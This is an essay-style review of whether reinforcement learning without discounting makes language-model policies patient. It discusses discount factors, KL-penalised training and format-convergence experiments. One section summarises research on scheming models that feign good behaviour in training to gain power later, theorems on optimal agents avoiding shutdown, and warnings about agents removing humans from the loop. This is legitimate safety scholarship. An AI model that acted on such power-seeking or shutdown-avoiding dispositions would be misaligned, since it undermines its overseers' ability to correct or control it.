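# Whether a policy trained without discounting acquires patience as a disposition

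## What the training objective says about time, and what a patient policy would be

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers use it on large language models, especially for tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The reward usually depends only on the final outcome, not on how quickly the model reached it. Researchers call such training undiscounted.

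In economics and psychology, patience is roughly the willingness to wait for a larger reward instead of taking a smaller one now, and a discount rate measures how impatient someone is. Training with no discount on delay does not necessarily produce a model without impatience, because an objective that ignores the number of steps favours neither short solutions nor long ones. Among solutions that all succeed, something else must determine how long the model takes, and whether the resulting behaviour counts as patience is a separate question.

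### One model and one maths problem

A language model given a maths problem, for example, writes its solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until it produces a special token that ends the response. A checker then compares the final answer with the correct one and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) formulates this as a Markov decision process, the field's standard way of describing a task by its states, actions and rewards. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token, which is added to the end of the current state to form the next one. The reward is zero for every token except the last, which receives the score for the whole response. A reward that comes only at the end is called a terminal reward. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement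 Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) starts from the same structure for maths reasoning.

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action. For a language model, the policy is the trained model, which computes a probability for each possible next token. A trajectory is one complete run of the policy on a task, here from the prompt to the final answer. An episode is the stretch of activity that one reward in training covers. In the maths case the trajectory and the episode coincide, because the model gives one response to each problem and gets one reward for it. They can differ when a model's actions have consequences after the reward has arrived.

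### The return, with and without a discount

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which the reward shrinks for each step of delay. With a single reward at the end, the return (the discounted total that training tries to maximize) has only one term. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, write the average return of a policy π as

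$$J_\gamma(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\tau-1}\cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{success}\}\right]$$

Here τ is the length of the trajectory in steps, and the second factor is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average runs over problems and over the responses that the policy might give to them. (The exponent is τ − 1 because a reward on the very first step involves no delay.)

When γ = 1, the first factor equals 1 for every length, so length no longer appears in the objective. The objective is then the average of a quantity that is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, which is the probability of success.

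At γ = 0.999, a success on step 100 is worth 0.999⁹⁹, or about 0.906, and a success on step 1,000 is worth about 0.368. At γ = 1, both are worth 1. Even a discount of 0.1% per token halves the value of a correct answer about every 693 tokens, and responses from reasoning models are often much longer than that.

The two objectives differ most clearly in how much extra accuracy justifies a longer solution. Suppose one policy writes 100-token solutions and gets 40% of the problems right, while another writes 1,000-token solutions. At γ = 0.999, the second policy needs to get about 98% right to match the first policy's return. At γ = 1, any accuracy above 40% gives it the higher return.

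Discounting can still matter when each episode has only one reward, at the end, because a language model determines when its response ends. If every response had the same length, γ would shrink all returns by the same factor and leave the ranking of policies unchanged. When lengths vary, a γ below 1 shrinks the return more for longer responses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) accordingly treats the discount factor as setting "the preference over response conciseness".

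Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, distinguish discounting that belongs to the task from discounting that the designer adds. It belongs to the task if the reward loses value with time, as money does under inflation, or if the process may stop at random for reasons outside the agent's control. A constant chance of 1 − γ of termination at each step gives the same objective as a discount factor of γ, so γ = 0.999 is equivalent to a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping at each token. A correct answer to a maths problem is as correct at token 1,000 as at token 100, so unless something might interrupt the response, a γ below 1 seems to be the designer's addition.

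Designers have sometimes added a discount for reasons that had little to do with time. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) used γ = 0.95 as its standard setting. On a film-review task, training at γ = 1 reached about the same sentiment scores but produced noticeably less natural text. At γ = 0.95, a success after 100 steps keeps about 0.6% of its value. That discount is far too steep to reflect how much anyone minds waiting for a hundred tokens, and it makes more sense as a way to stabilize training.

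More recent practice mostly omits the discount. Sample code in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes γ as "often 1.0" for language models. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a reward that multiplies correctness by one minus a weighted length term, where a weight of zero gives the standard reward. The usual objective can therefore fairly be called undiscounted, though not every training run uses it.

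In practice, training also slightly penalizes taking longer in other ways. Developers cap the length of responses, and some add a penalty as a response nears the cap, as *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on a reasoning model, describes. Many training runs also penalize the policy for departing from the starting model, which is the pretrained or instruction-tuned model from which reinforcement learning begins. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that this penalty builds up disproportionately on longer responses, so it mildly discourages length unless developers turn it off.

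### The robot that never got faster

A well-known textbook exercise shows what can happen when an objective doesn't penalize delay. A designer trains a robot to run a maze, giving it a reward of +1 for escaping and zero at all other times. Each run is an episode, and rewards are not discounted. After much training, the robot is no better at escaping. Readers have to explain what went wrong and whether the designer has communicated the goal to the robot.

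The designer has rewarded the robot for escaping but not for escaping quickly, so an escape is worth 1 whether it takes ten moves or ten thousand. If the maze is finite and has no traps, and there is no time limit, even a robot that wanders at random eventually gets out with probability one. Its return was therefore at the maximum before training began, and the learning algorithm had nothing to improve. The usual fix is a reward of −1 for every step before the escape. *CS 4804 Homework 8 Solution Sketches*, an answer sheet from a Virginia Tech course, notes that in a similar goal-reaching problem, removing the −1 per move makes loitering as acceptable as heading for the goal.

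The robot kept whatever pace it had at the start, because nothing in the reward favored going faster or slower. The exercise therefore does not show that undiscounted training makes an agent slow.

The maths case also differs from the maze in that a wandering robot always finds the exit, whereas a language model that writes at random will almost never reach the right answer. So the objective gives the model plenty to learn about how to be right, and time can matter indirectly because more steps may make a correct answer more likely.

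### Useful delay and idle delay

Suppose a policy has written part of a solution and could answer now with probability *p* of being right. Or it could write *k* more tokens and then answer with probability *p′*. Under a discount factor γ, the extra tokens raise the return if

$$\gamma^{k}\,p' > p$$

and at γ = 1 this reduces to *p′* > *p*. Useful delay means extra steps that raise the chance of success, so that *p′* is greater than *p*. Idle delay means extra steps that leave the chance of success unchanged. (Extra steps can also do harm, as when a model talks itself out of a correct answer. The undiscounted objective counts against those, but because they cost accuracy and not because they take time.)

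Under the undiscounted objective, a policy that takes helpful steps has a higher expected return than an otherwise identical policy that skips them, however many steps there are and however little they help. For example, spending 900 extra tokens to raise the chance of success from 40% to 41% increases the expected return at γ = 1 but cuts it by more than half at γ = 0.999.

With idle delay, the two sides of the inequality are equal at γ = 1, so the objective ranks trajectories that earn the same final reward equally, whatever their length. A policy that always picks the shortest of them has exactly the same return as one that pads every answer or one that picks among them at random. Even a slight discount would break the tie in favour of the shorter ones, as Ayoub and colleagues prove under certain conditions.

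Whether a step is useful or idle depends on the problem and the model. Substituting the answer back into the original equation may catch a mistake in a hard algebra problem, but checking 7 + 5 is almost useless. A stronger model may gain nothing from a check that helps a weaker one. So if a model's solutions grow from 100 tokens to 1,000 during training, the growth could be useful delay that the objective rewards or idle delay that it doesn't penalize, and an observer can't tell which from the token count alone.

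### Three meanings of patience

Much of the difficulty in this subject comes from using "patient" in three senses. The word can describe the objective, which at γ = 1 counts a delayed success as much as a prompt one by definition. This is a fact about the scoring rule, not about the model. People also call a policy patient because its trajectories are long. Finally, the word can refer to a disposition, a stable tendency of the trained policy to weight later outcomes nearly as much as earlier ones, including in choices its training never covered.

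A long trajectory is poor evidence of patience. A model might start every solution by restating the problem and end with a summary because many worked solutions in its pretraining data have this format. Its trajectories would be long even if it never weighed sooner rewards against later ones. A short trajectory doesn't show impatience either. A skilled solver may need only 100 tokens for the problem and still, in some other task, pass up a small reward now for a larger one much later.

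A better measure is the effective discount rate, the rate that best describes a policy's choices, whatever rate its developers used in training. Estimating it requires choices in which waiting leads to a better outcome. If a policy is as likely to take a 40% chance of success at step 100 as a 98% chance at step 1,000, its choices fit a discount factor of about 0.999. Choices among equally successful trajectories are much less informative, because a policy that always takes the shorter one might discount slightly or might just have a habit of brevity without discounting at all. Some researchers instead elicit a rate by offering language models hypothetical payments at different dates.

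The undiscounted objective still has a limited horizon. In the formalism of *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, the process enters a state with no further reward once the response ends. The objective therefore gives full weight to every moment within the episode and no weight to anything after it. For this training to make a model care about outcomes next week, the model would have to generalize past the point where its training reward stops.

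### Where the views divide

There are five main views about what selects among equally successful trajectories and whether the outcome amounts to patience. The most direct is that training without a penalty for delay produces policies that tolerate it. A second is that the starting model's typical trajectory lengths persist wherever the reward does not change them. A third is that the optimizer, the algorithm that turns rewards into changes in the model, can make trajectories longer or shorter through details that are not in the objective. A fourth is that training favours haste even at γ = 1, because each additional step is another opportunity to fail. The most sceptical view is that language models have no single time preference for training to shape, and that their apparent patience varies with the task and the wording.

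These views differ on two questions that experiments can address. The first is whether changing the discount in training changes how long a policy takes. The second is whether any tolerance of delay that training produces carries over to other tasks and to outcomes after the episode ends.

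## The view that undiscounted training produces patient policies

An undiscounted objective gives a late success as much credit as an early one, so it seems natural to expect a policy trained on it to treat the two alike. The arguments for this view come largely from people who are mainly worried that advanced AI systems might pursue long-term goals of their own and seek power to achieve them. They base their case on what undiscounted training rewards, what kinds of goals are easy to learn, and mathematical results about far-sighted agents.

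### Early investment for a late payoff

Suppose an agent has to fix a fault in a large program. On the direct route, it edits the line that looks wrong and submits the result, which takes 10 steps and works 80% of the time. On the prepared route, it first reads the surrounding code and writes some tests, which takes 200 steps in all and works 90% of the time. With one factor of γ for each step, the two routes at γ = 0.99 are worth

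$$0.80\times 0.99^{10}\approx 0.72 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.90\times 0.99^{200}\approx 0.12$$

(Using the exponent τ − 1 from the earlier formula would change 0.72 to 0.73 and make no other important difference.) With discounting, the direct route is worth six times as much as the prepared route, although it fails twice as often. At γ = 1, the direct route is worth 0.80 and the prepared route 0.90. The prepared route is worth more only when γ is above about 0.9994, so a discount of 0.1% per step is enough to reverse the ranking.

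Undiscounted training therefore does favour a kind of investment. Reading code brings the agent no immediate reward and helps only by improving its chance of success much later.

It is less certain that the agent learns to invest. Each run returns only a 1 or a 0, and over 100 runs of each route the expected gap is ten successes, about twice the standard error. An agent that never tries the prepared route gets no evidence for that route. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* reports that learning from outcome rewards slows as tasks require longer trajectories, and that these rewards produced no progress on extremely hard maths problems.

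The prepared route wins only because of the extra ten percentage points, so training favors delay only when it is useful. An agent could respond fully to that training pressure by learning to write tests before editing code, without acquiring any general attitude to waiting.

### Goals without a deadline

A different argument concerns the goals that the trained policy acquires. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether advanced AI systems might perform well in training to gain power later. Such systems would need goals that extend past the episode, which Carlsmith defines as the period whose consequences training actively pressures the model to care about. He writes that the basic reason to expect such goals is that "goals don't come with temporal limitations by default".

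Carlsmith gives the example of a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem. The natural goal for it to learn is to solve the problem. The goal of solving it within five minutes and being indifferent afterwards includes an extra condition, which something in training would have to supply. Carlsmith compares the goal without a time limit to the outlook of people who discount the future only because it is uncertain or beyond their influence, not because they think it matters less.

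Training at γ = 1 modestly supports this argument because it gives the policy no incentive to become sensitive to time. The argument can hold even if training doesn't reward patience, as long as training doesn't make the policy impatient.

Carlsmith also gives the main reason for doubt. Training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about anything after the episode, and it penalizes such concern whenever it costs reward. He imagines the maths model spending its five minutes on a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, because it calculates that this makes an eventual solution more likely. Training would penalize that. Developers could also create such conflicts deliberately, for example by offering a model that collects gold coins the chance to give up coins now for more coins after the episode, and training it not to accept. (He expects this to work less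 well once a model understands that it is in training, because it might then refuse the trade for strategic reasons.)

But the penalty applies only where the wider goal changes what the model does. Solving a maths problem now is usually the best way to ensure it is ever solved, so a model with the unlimited goal and a model with the five-minute goal would write the same answers and get the same rewards. The reward doesn't distinguish between the two goals, just as it doesn't distinguish between equally successful trajectories of different lengths. If the model learns the unlimited goal, it does so because that goal is simpler or because the model was already close to it.

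It is unclear how much simplicity matters. Carlsmith thinks a power-seeking model's goals probably can be simpler in some sense, but he gives arguments from simplicity little independent weight. Also, a goal without a deadline doesn't necessarily make a model patient. The goal can still include a preference for finishing sooner, or it may not be about the future at all. Carlsmith mentions, for example, a model that cares whether its answer is honest but not what the answer leads to.

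A model might also learn to work within a limit of 100 clicks or a certain number of tokens, and it isn't clear how many hours or days that limit would amount to once the model acts in the world. Carlsmith takes this uncertainty as a reason to expect more goals that outlast the episode, since a limit learned in clicks may not match the episode's length in calendar time.

He treats the length of the episode as a separate matter. Training a model on consequences up to a month away would still put no pressure on it to care about the month after that. But he thinks long episodes make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely, mainly because the model would get used to reasoning about distant consequences and get better at predicting them. He also has what he calls a very hazy intuition that a model trained to care about a month or a year is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite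 future than one trained on five minutes. He considers defending this intuition on grounds of simplicity but finds he can't, because "five minutes" is not clearly a simpler limit than "a month".

If long episodes produce patience, removing the discount is not enough by itself. A model would learn little about the later stages of a long episode under a steep discount, since at γ = 0.99 a reward 1,000 steps away is multiplied by about 0.00004. But an undiscounted five-minute episode contains no rewards more than five minutes away. Carlsmith describes one way around this limit on short episodes, which is to reward behaviour according to whether a human judges that it will lead to good long-term results, such as a company's profit in a year. A model trained this way might learn to care about the profit, or it might learn to please the judge.

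### Far-sighted agents and open options

The most formal support comes from theorems about power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied agents that choose perfectly in a known environment with finitely many states. They define the power of a state as how well such an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

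Here *R* is a reward function, which assigns a reward to each state, and *V\** is the highest discounted total reward the agent can collect from state *s* onwards. The formula leaves out the reward for *s*, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

One of their small examples shows how γ affects power. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A dead end, where the agent can only stay put, has a power of 1/2 at every γ. A state from which the agent can either stay or move to a neighbour and settle there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. In a second version, the agent can visit the neighbour but has to come straight back. The state's power is still 2/3 for an agent that looks one step ahead (γ near 0), because it still has two choices for the next step. Patience,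 in this setting, makes an agent care about which options last, so for a far-sighted agent (γ near 1) the state's power falls to 7/12. That agent can't stay at the neighbour and can at best collect its reward every other step.

The theorems then compare actions across goals by shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way. An action tends to be optimal, in the theorems' sense, if, for any reward function, it is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled versions as the alternative is. Turner and colleagues prove that an action tends to be optimal when it leads to everything the alternative leads to, in a suitably symmetrical sense, and possibly keeps more options open. This holds for every γ from 0 to 1, so it doesn't depend on patience, but few environments are symmetrical enough for it to apply.

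The results that cover more environments assume γ = 1. They imply that optimal agents tend to end up in larger sets of long-run states and so tend to avoid being shut down, since shutdown is a single state with no exit. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it optimal not to walk straight into a ghost. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) says that greedier optimal policies might gather short-term power, while policies that remain optimal as γ approaches 1 might gather long-term power.

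The stronger results do not cover language models, even though developers also train them at γ = 1. In the theorems, γ = 1 means maximizing the average reward per step over an endless process, so a reward that comes only once counts for nothing. A language model in training gets exactly one reward before the episode ends, so every response it could give would be worth zero under that objective.

The mismatch can be repaired. If each finished response is treated as a state that lasts forever and yields its score at every step, average reward equals the probability of success. With a cap on length, the number of states is finite and the theorem applies. Stopping now leads to one finished text, while continuing keeps many reachable, so continuing tends to be optimal when scores are shuffled among the texts. But a maths checker gives 1 to every text with the right answer instead of shuffling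 scores. So the theorem gives the model a reason not to stop too early, which is useful delay again, but no reason to prefer the longer of two correct responses.

Such results may also have limited predictive value. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but argues that in many situations none of an agent's options gives it clearly more power than the others, so the idea doesn't help predict what the agent will do. The paper argues that the idea should be more predictive when an agent has a chance at absolute or near-absolute power.

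Proposals for regulation start from a similar picture of far-sighted agents. In the *Science* article *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn about "long-term planning agents", systems that plan over long time horizons far more effectively than people. If an agent aims to maximize its reward and humans might at some point withhold that reward, the agent has a strong incentive to "take humans out of the loop" if it can. Cohen and colleagues propose that governments forbid developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind, partly because tests are unlikely to reveal the danger. A summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, also titled *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), describes the difficulty of testing as finding out whether a system would evade human control without giving it the opportunity. *AI Agents Should be Regulated*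 (2025) repeats the warning for agents built on language models, and suggests that improvements in their reasoning could eventually lead to long-term planning agents.

If the warning is right, it matters a great deal whether ordinary training produces such agents. Cohen and colleagues start with an agent that already plans far ahead to maximize reward, but a policy that has scored well on an undiscounted objective may not do this.

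### Optimal policies and trained ones

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments, though they expect the main conclusions to hold more widely. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show that an agent need not be close to optimal to tend to seek power. It is enough that its decision procedure is retargetable, which means roughly that changing its goal can redirect its choices from one outcome to another. This weakens the objection that real policies are imperfect, but retargetability does not establish how heavily an agent discounts delay.

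*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers an agent that faces the option of shutdown in a situation its training didn't cover. Many reward functions fit the training data equally well and differ only in the new situation. Under some of them, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown and repeatedly returning to a rewarding state. The argument assumes a high enough discount factor, because an agent that discounted steeply would gain little from the repeated visits. This is a serious limitation for the question of whether training produces patience, because the result only describes what an agent would do if it were already patient.

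Turner himself criticizes the step from objective to policy. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward, in the algorithms he discusses, only makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, or as he puts it, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". These algorithms include the family that developers mostly use on language models. He thinks people commonly misread a reward function as a statement of what the agent will want.

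The discount alters how strongly training reinforces the moves that begin long runs. If a successful 200-step run earns a reward of 1 at the end, the algorithm credits its opening moves with about 0.13 at γ = 0.99 and with 1 at γ = 1. The policy does not receive the discount and apply it to its own choices. A model might learn the direct route under one setting and the prepared route under the other without representing delay in either case.

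Turner considers the objection that training selects for policies with high reward and so should produce policies that aim at reward. He answers that, by the same reasoning, evolution should have produced animals that aim at genetic fitness, since it selected for fitness, but it didn't. Selection for reward is equally strong selection for whatever reliably comes with reward. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects just as much. In successful runs on the prepared route in the debugging example, the agent read the code, wrote tests and waited a long time for its reward, and nothing in the reward identifies the waiting as the part to learn.

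Some theorems guarantee that certain learning algorithms reach an optimal policy, which could support the argument. Turner replies that these theorems require an agent to explore its options far more thoroughly than any real system would, since a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

Not everyone shares his view. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response to the essay, notes that the writer Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter. If Gwern is right about language models, the case for patience is stronger, but only within an episode. A policy that aimed at its undiscounted reward would give full weight to a success at the end of a long episode, but that aim would give it no reason to care about anything afterwards.

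Turner's criticism also leaves open whether patience emerges. It rules out inferring this disposition directly from the scoring rule, so anyone who expects patience has to explain why training would reinforce it instead of a collection of narrower habits.

### Whether long tasks teach a general tolerance of delay

A possible explanation is that narrow habits stop being enough as tasks get longer. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, an essay about whether AI systems will come to behave as if they had desires, observes that long projects run into unforeseen obstacles. An agent that switches targets whenever a plan fails will rarely finish such a project, so the agent that succeeds is likely to be one that "keeps stubbornly reorienting towards some particular target". The essay makes no claim about what goes on inside such an agent, and it adds that the target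 need not be the one its developers intended.

The argument could be extended to patience. Developers train one model on thousands of long tasks in programming, research and office work. The useful preparation differs from task to task, but all of them require the model to continue through many unrewarded steps. A general tolerance of delay might be easier to learn than a separate habit of persistence for each kind of task, so the model could become patient even though no single reward was specifically for patience.

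This seems to me the best version of the view, but it depends heavily on how varied the tasks are. Carlsmith gives the related example of a trader who has absorbed the right rules of thumb for the bond market. The trader will often do better there than someone who reasons through every trade, but the same rules would work badly in cryptocurrency. Pressure to perform well in a narrow range of situations favours rules of thumb, while pressure to adapt across many favours explicit reasoning toward a goal. A model trained only on long maths problems might therefore learn how to do them and little else about time.

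Persistence is also not quite the same as patience. A chess program pursues checkmate persistently in the essay's sense, because it can win from almost any position whatever its opponent does. We can't infer from this whether it would take a small reward today over a larger one next month. A critical review posted under the essay makes a similar point about generalization, that an agent's internal structure could lead it to pursue long-term goals in the situations it was trained for but not in very different ones.

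Recent descriptions of agents at work are weak evidence against the view. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, lists declaring a half-finished job done and drifting away from the goal among the typical failures. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) finds that agents which choose by scoring one step at a time make early commitments they can't undo, and that looking even one step ahead avoids some of these mistakes. Such failures could come from impatience, but they could equally come from a lack of skill, since an agent that can't foresee the benefit of preparing will skip the preparation however little it discounts the future.

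One can also make the opposite mistake, crediting undiscounted training with persistence that comes from elsewhere. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question how much of an agent's ability on long tasks comes from the model and how much from the harness, the software around it. A harness that sends the model back to work until every test passes will make almost any model look persistent. A language model also has habits from pretraining before its first long task, a complication that Turner mentions in his essay but says he has not yet tried to analyse.

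## The view that the starting model decides

Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has a usual way of solving problems and a usual solution length. According to the second view, training preserves these habits wherever the reward does not favor one approach or length over another. The model's pace would then come from pretraining and from instruction tuning, which trains a model on example questions and answers. Training without a discount would not change that pace.

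The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example of how much these stages can differ. When asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush and then continues with governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model built on it, answers in two sentences and stops. Tülu had been through several kinds of training, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. But the two models differ greatly in when they stop, so a developer's choice between them changes the behavior that reinforcement learning starts from.

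### Conditioning on success

The main theoretical support comes from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*. They argue that, among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find the one closest to the starting model. They measure closeness by KL divergence, which for two probability distributions *q* and *p* is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_{y} q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

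Here *y* runs over the possible outputs. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and large when *q* often produces outputs that *p* almost never does. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The divergence of *q* from *p* generally differs from that of *p* from *q*.

Shenfeld and colleagues break an idealized training update into two steps. The first takes the current policy's responses to a problem, discards the failures and rescales the probabilities of the successes so that they sum to 1. They prove that the result is closer to the current policy than any other distribution that always succeeds. The second step fits the model to this distribution by making the successful responses as likely as possible. If the model can't match the distribution exactly, some probability may return to failures, so the two steps repeat.

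Suppose a starting model answers a problem with a short correct solution 6% of the time, a long correct solution 2% of the time and a wrong answer the other 92%. Successes make up 8% of the total. Conditioning on success therefore gives 6/8 = 75% short solutions and 2/8 = 25% long ones, the same three-to-one ratio as before. Here is how that policy compares with some others that always succeed:

| Policy | Short successes | Long successes | Failures | KL divergence from the start (nats) |
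|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6% | 2% | 92% | 0 |
| Conditioned on success | 75% | 25% | 0% | 2.53 |
| Even split | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2.67 |
| Short only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.81 |
| Long only | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.91 |

The undiscounted objective gives the last four policies the same return. Closeness to the starting model breaks the tie in favour of the old ratio, but not by much. A policy that dropped long solutions altogether would be only 0.29 nats further from the starting model, so a fairly weak pressure from elsewhere could change the result.

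The theorem's conditions are demanding. Shenfeld and colleagues prove convergence for exponential families, which are probability models with convenient geometry, and they assume that some policy in the class always succeeds. A language model gives every token some probability, so it can at best approach perfect success. They acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet the geometric condition, which may prevent exact convergence. The proof also requires each fit to be exact or the errors to shrink quickly enough. A real gradient update moves the policy only part of the way and can break the ratio, and the optimizer view starts from this problem.

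The theorem also treats a whole response as one action. But a network solving maths problems chooses tokens one at a time and uses the same parameters for every problem, so learning to stop early on one problem may shorten its answers to others. For an agent, the environment may also be partly random, and keeping only the successful runs then keeps those that succeeded by luck.

The debugging agent's direct route works 80% of the time and its prepared route 90%. If each round reinforces the routes in proportion to their successes, the odds of preparing grow by a factor of 0.90/0.80 = 1.125 per round. An agent that initially prepares 5% of the time would do so about 36% of the time after 20 rounds and 85% after 40. If the routes worked equally often, the odds would not change. This idealized procedure therefore gradually increases useful delay but leaves idle delay at the starting model's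 level.

### The same result from an explicit penalty

A simpler argument is available when developers penalize the policy for departing from the starting model. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, derive the ideal policy for such training. In simplified notation, it is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where π₀ is the reference policy (here the starting model), *R* is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. Two responses with the same reward are multiplied by the same factor, so their ratio stays as it was. Song and Zhu reach this by dividing the KL divergence into a part between groups of responses and a part within each group. Moving probability around within a group of equal reward adds divergence and gains nothing, so the ideal policy leaves the reference proportions intact.

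With β = 0.2, the starting model in the example would end with about 69.6% short successes, 23.2% long successes and 7.2% failures. A weaker penalty would leave fewer failures but the same three-to-one ratio of short to long successes.

Song and Zhu tested the formula by training Qwen3.5-9B to choose the next of eight safety tests and, separately, the next of twelve checkpoints in a physics problem. After a correction for incomplete training, the predicted and measured changes in the model's choices had correlations of 0.76 and 0.89. The correction was needed because training had only about a third of its ideal effect on the formula's scale. The model answered with short codes, so the experiment supports the general formula but doesn't test whether a mix of long and short solutions survives.

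Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, state the same result for two equally correct responses. They contrast it with self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that has seen a correct answer grades the model's attempts. Even the ideal outcome of self-distillation can widen the gap between a common solution and a rare one. In a toy problem with two equally rewarded regions, GRPO (group relative policy optimization, which scores each response against others for the same prompt) kept both regions as long as there was some penalty, while self-distillation collapsed to one.

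But Nicolicioiu and colleagues also say that ordinary reinforcement learning tends in practice to concentrate on fewer kinds of solution. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs, where correct paths had either 11 or 15 nodes. The model trained with GRPO used a relatively small variety of routes, even with a penalty, until they added a reward for diversity. Their measure counts the kinds of node a model visits, so it doesn't directly show how often the model took the longer paths.

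### What the forgetting experiments measured

*RL's Razor* studied forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and trained a robot-control model, OpenVLA 7B, to pick up a can. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate supplied answers. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They trained dozens of models under different settings and tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks.

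Models trained by reinforcement learning improved at the new task with almost no loss elsewhere, while models trained to imitate supplied solutions lost old abilities as they improved. The loss was worst in maths, where the solutions came from DeepSeek R1, a much larger reasoning model, so imitation pulled the small model toward R1's way of writing.

To study this more closely, they trained a small network to name a digit with the same parity as a handwritten one. Any even digit is a correct answer to a handwritten 4, so many different policies are perfect, much as in the maths case. A curve based only on KL divergence from the starting model accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% for the language models. Changes in the network's weights accounted for only 34% to 58%.

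They then worked out which perfect policy was closest to the starting network and trained a network to imitate its answers. This network forgot even less than the networks trained by reinforcement learning. So staying close to the starting network seems to reduce forgetting, whatever method achieves it. In a comparison of four methods on the chemistry task, the two that trained on the model's own current responses stayed closer to the starting model than the two that used outside answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the lower forgetting to training on a model's own responses, not to a KL penalty or the way the algorithm scores responses.

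There is some disagreement about this view. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) studied distillation, in which one model learns from another, and found that the learning rate affected forgetting much more than the source of the training responses did. A high enough learning rate might therefore erase the starting model's habits even when the model generates all of its own training responses.

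This evidence doesn't show that the old mix of solutions survives. Forgetting correlates with distance from the starting model, but a policy can stay fairly close to that model without being the closest successful one. In the worked example, dropping every long solution adds only a small distance, which an experiment on forgetting could easily miss.

### Training that settles on one format

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) studied the mix itself in *Echo Chamber*. They pretrained small models, with 150 million or 1 billion parameters, from scratch so that they knew exactly what was in the training text. The text included maths problems with solutions in three recognizable styles, two written as code and one in ordinary language. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on school-level maths problems, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and tracked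 the styles during this training.

The models quickly settled on one style and largely dropped the others, usually within a single pass through the problems. The winning style always came from pretraining, which partly supports the view. But the most common style at the start did not always win. One 150-million-parameter model began with 62% of its solutions in one code style and 28% in another, and ended up using the second almost exclusively.

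The second style was more accurate, and conditioning on success favours more accurate styles. If the second style were more than about 2.2 times as accurate as the first, it would outnumber the first among the successes. Even then, the first style should keep its share on problems that it sometimes solved. Accuracy also doesn't explain what happened when Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the first style in the pretraining text. The new model started with a similar mix of styles and was still more accurate in the second, yet it converged on the first, and its overall accuracy fell. The larger models usually moved to ordinary language, even in a case where it was initially their rarest style and not their most accurate.

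A stronger KL penalty preserved some of the minority style at about the same accuracy, which is consistent with the formula. A supporter of the view could also argue that the theorem concerns the closest policy a model can represent, and that a tiny network may be unable to do well in several styles at once.

That reply is less convincing for their most trivial observation. A model pretrained on only one code style initially used both single and double quotation marks around the notes in its programs, then settled on one kind during training. Both kinds work equally well, and even a small network can produce both. The choice might have gone along with some other feature that affected accuracy, but the starting ratio does not appear to have determined which kind the model kept.

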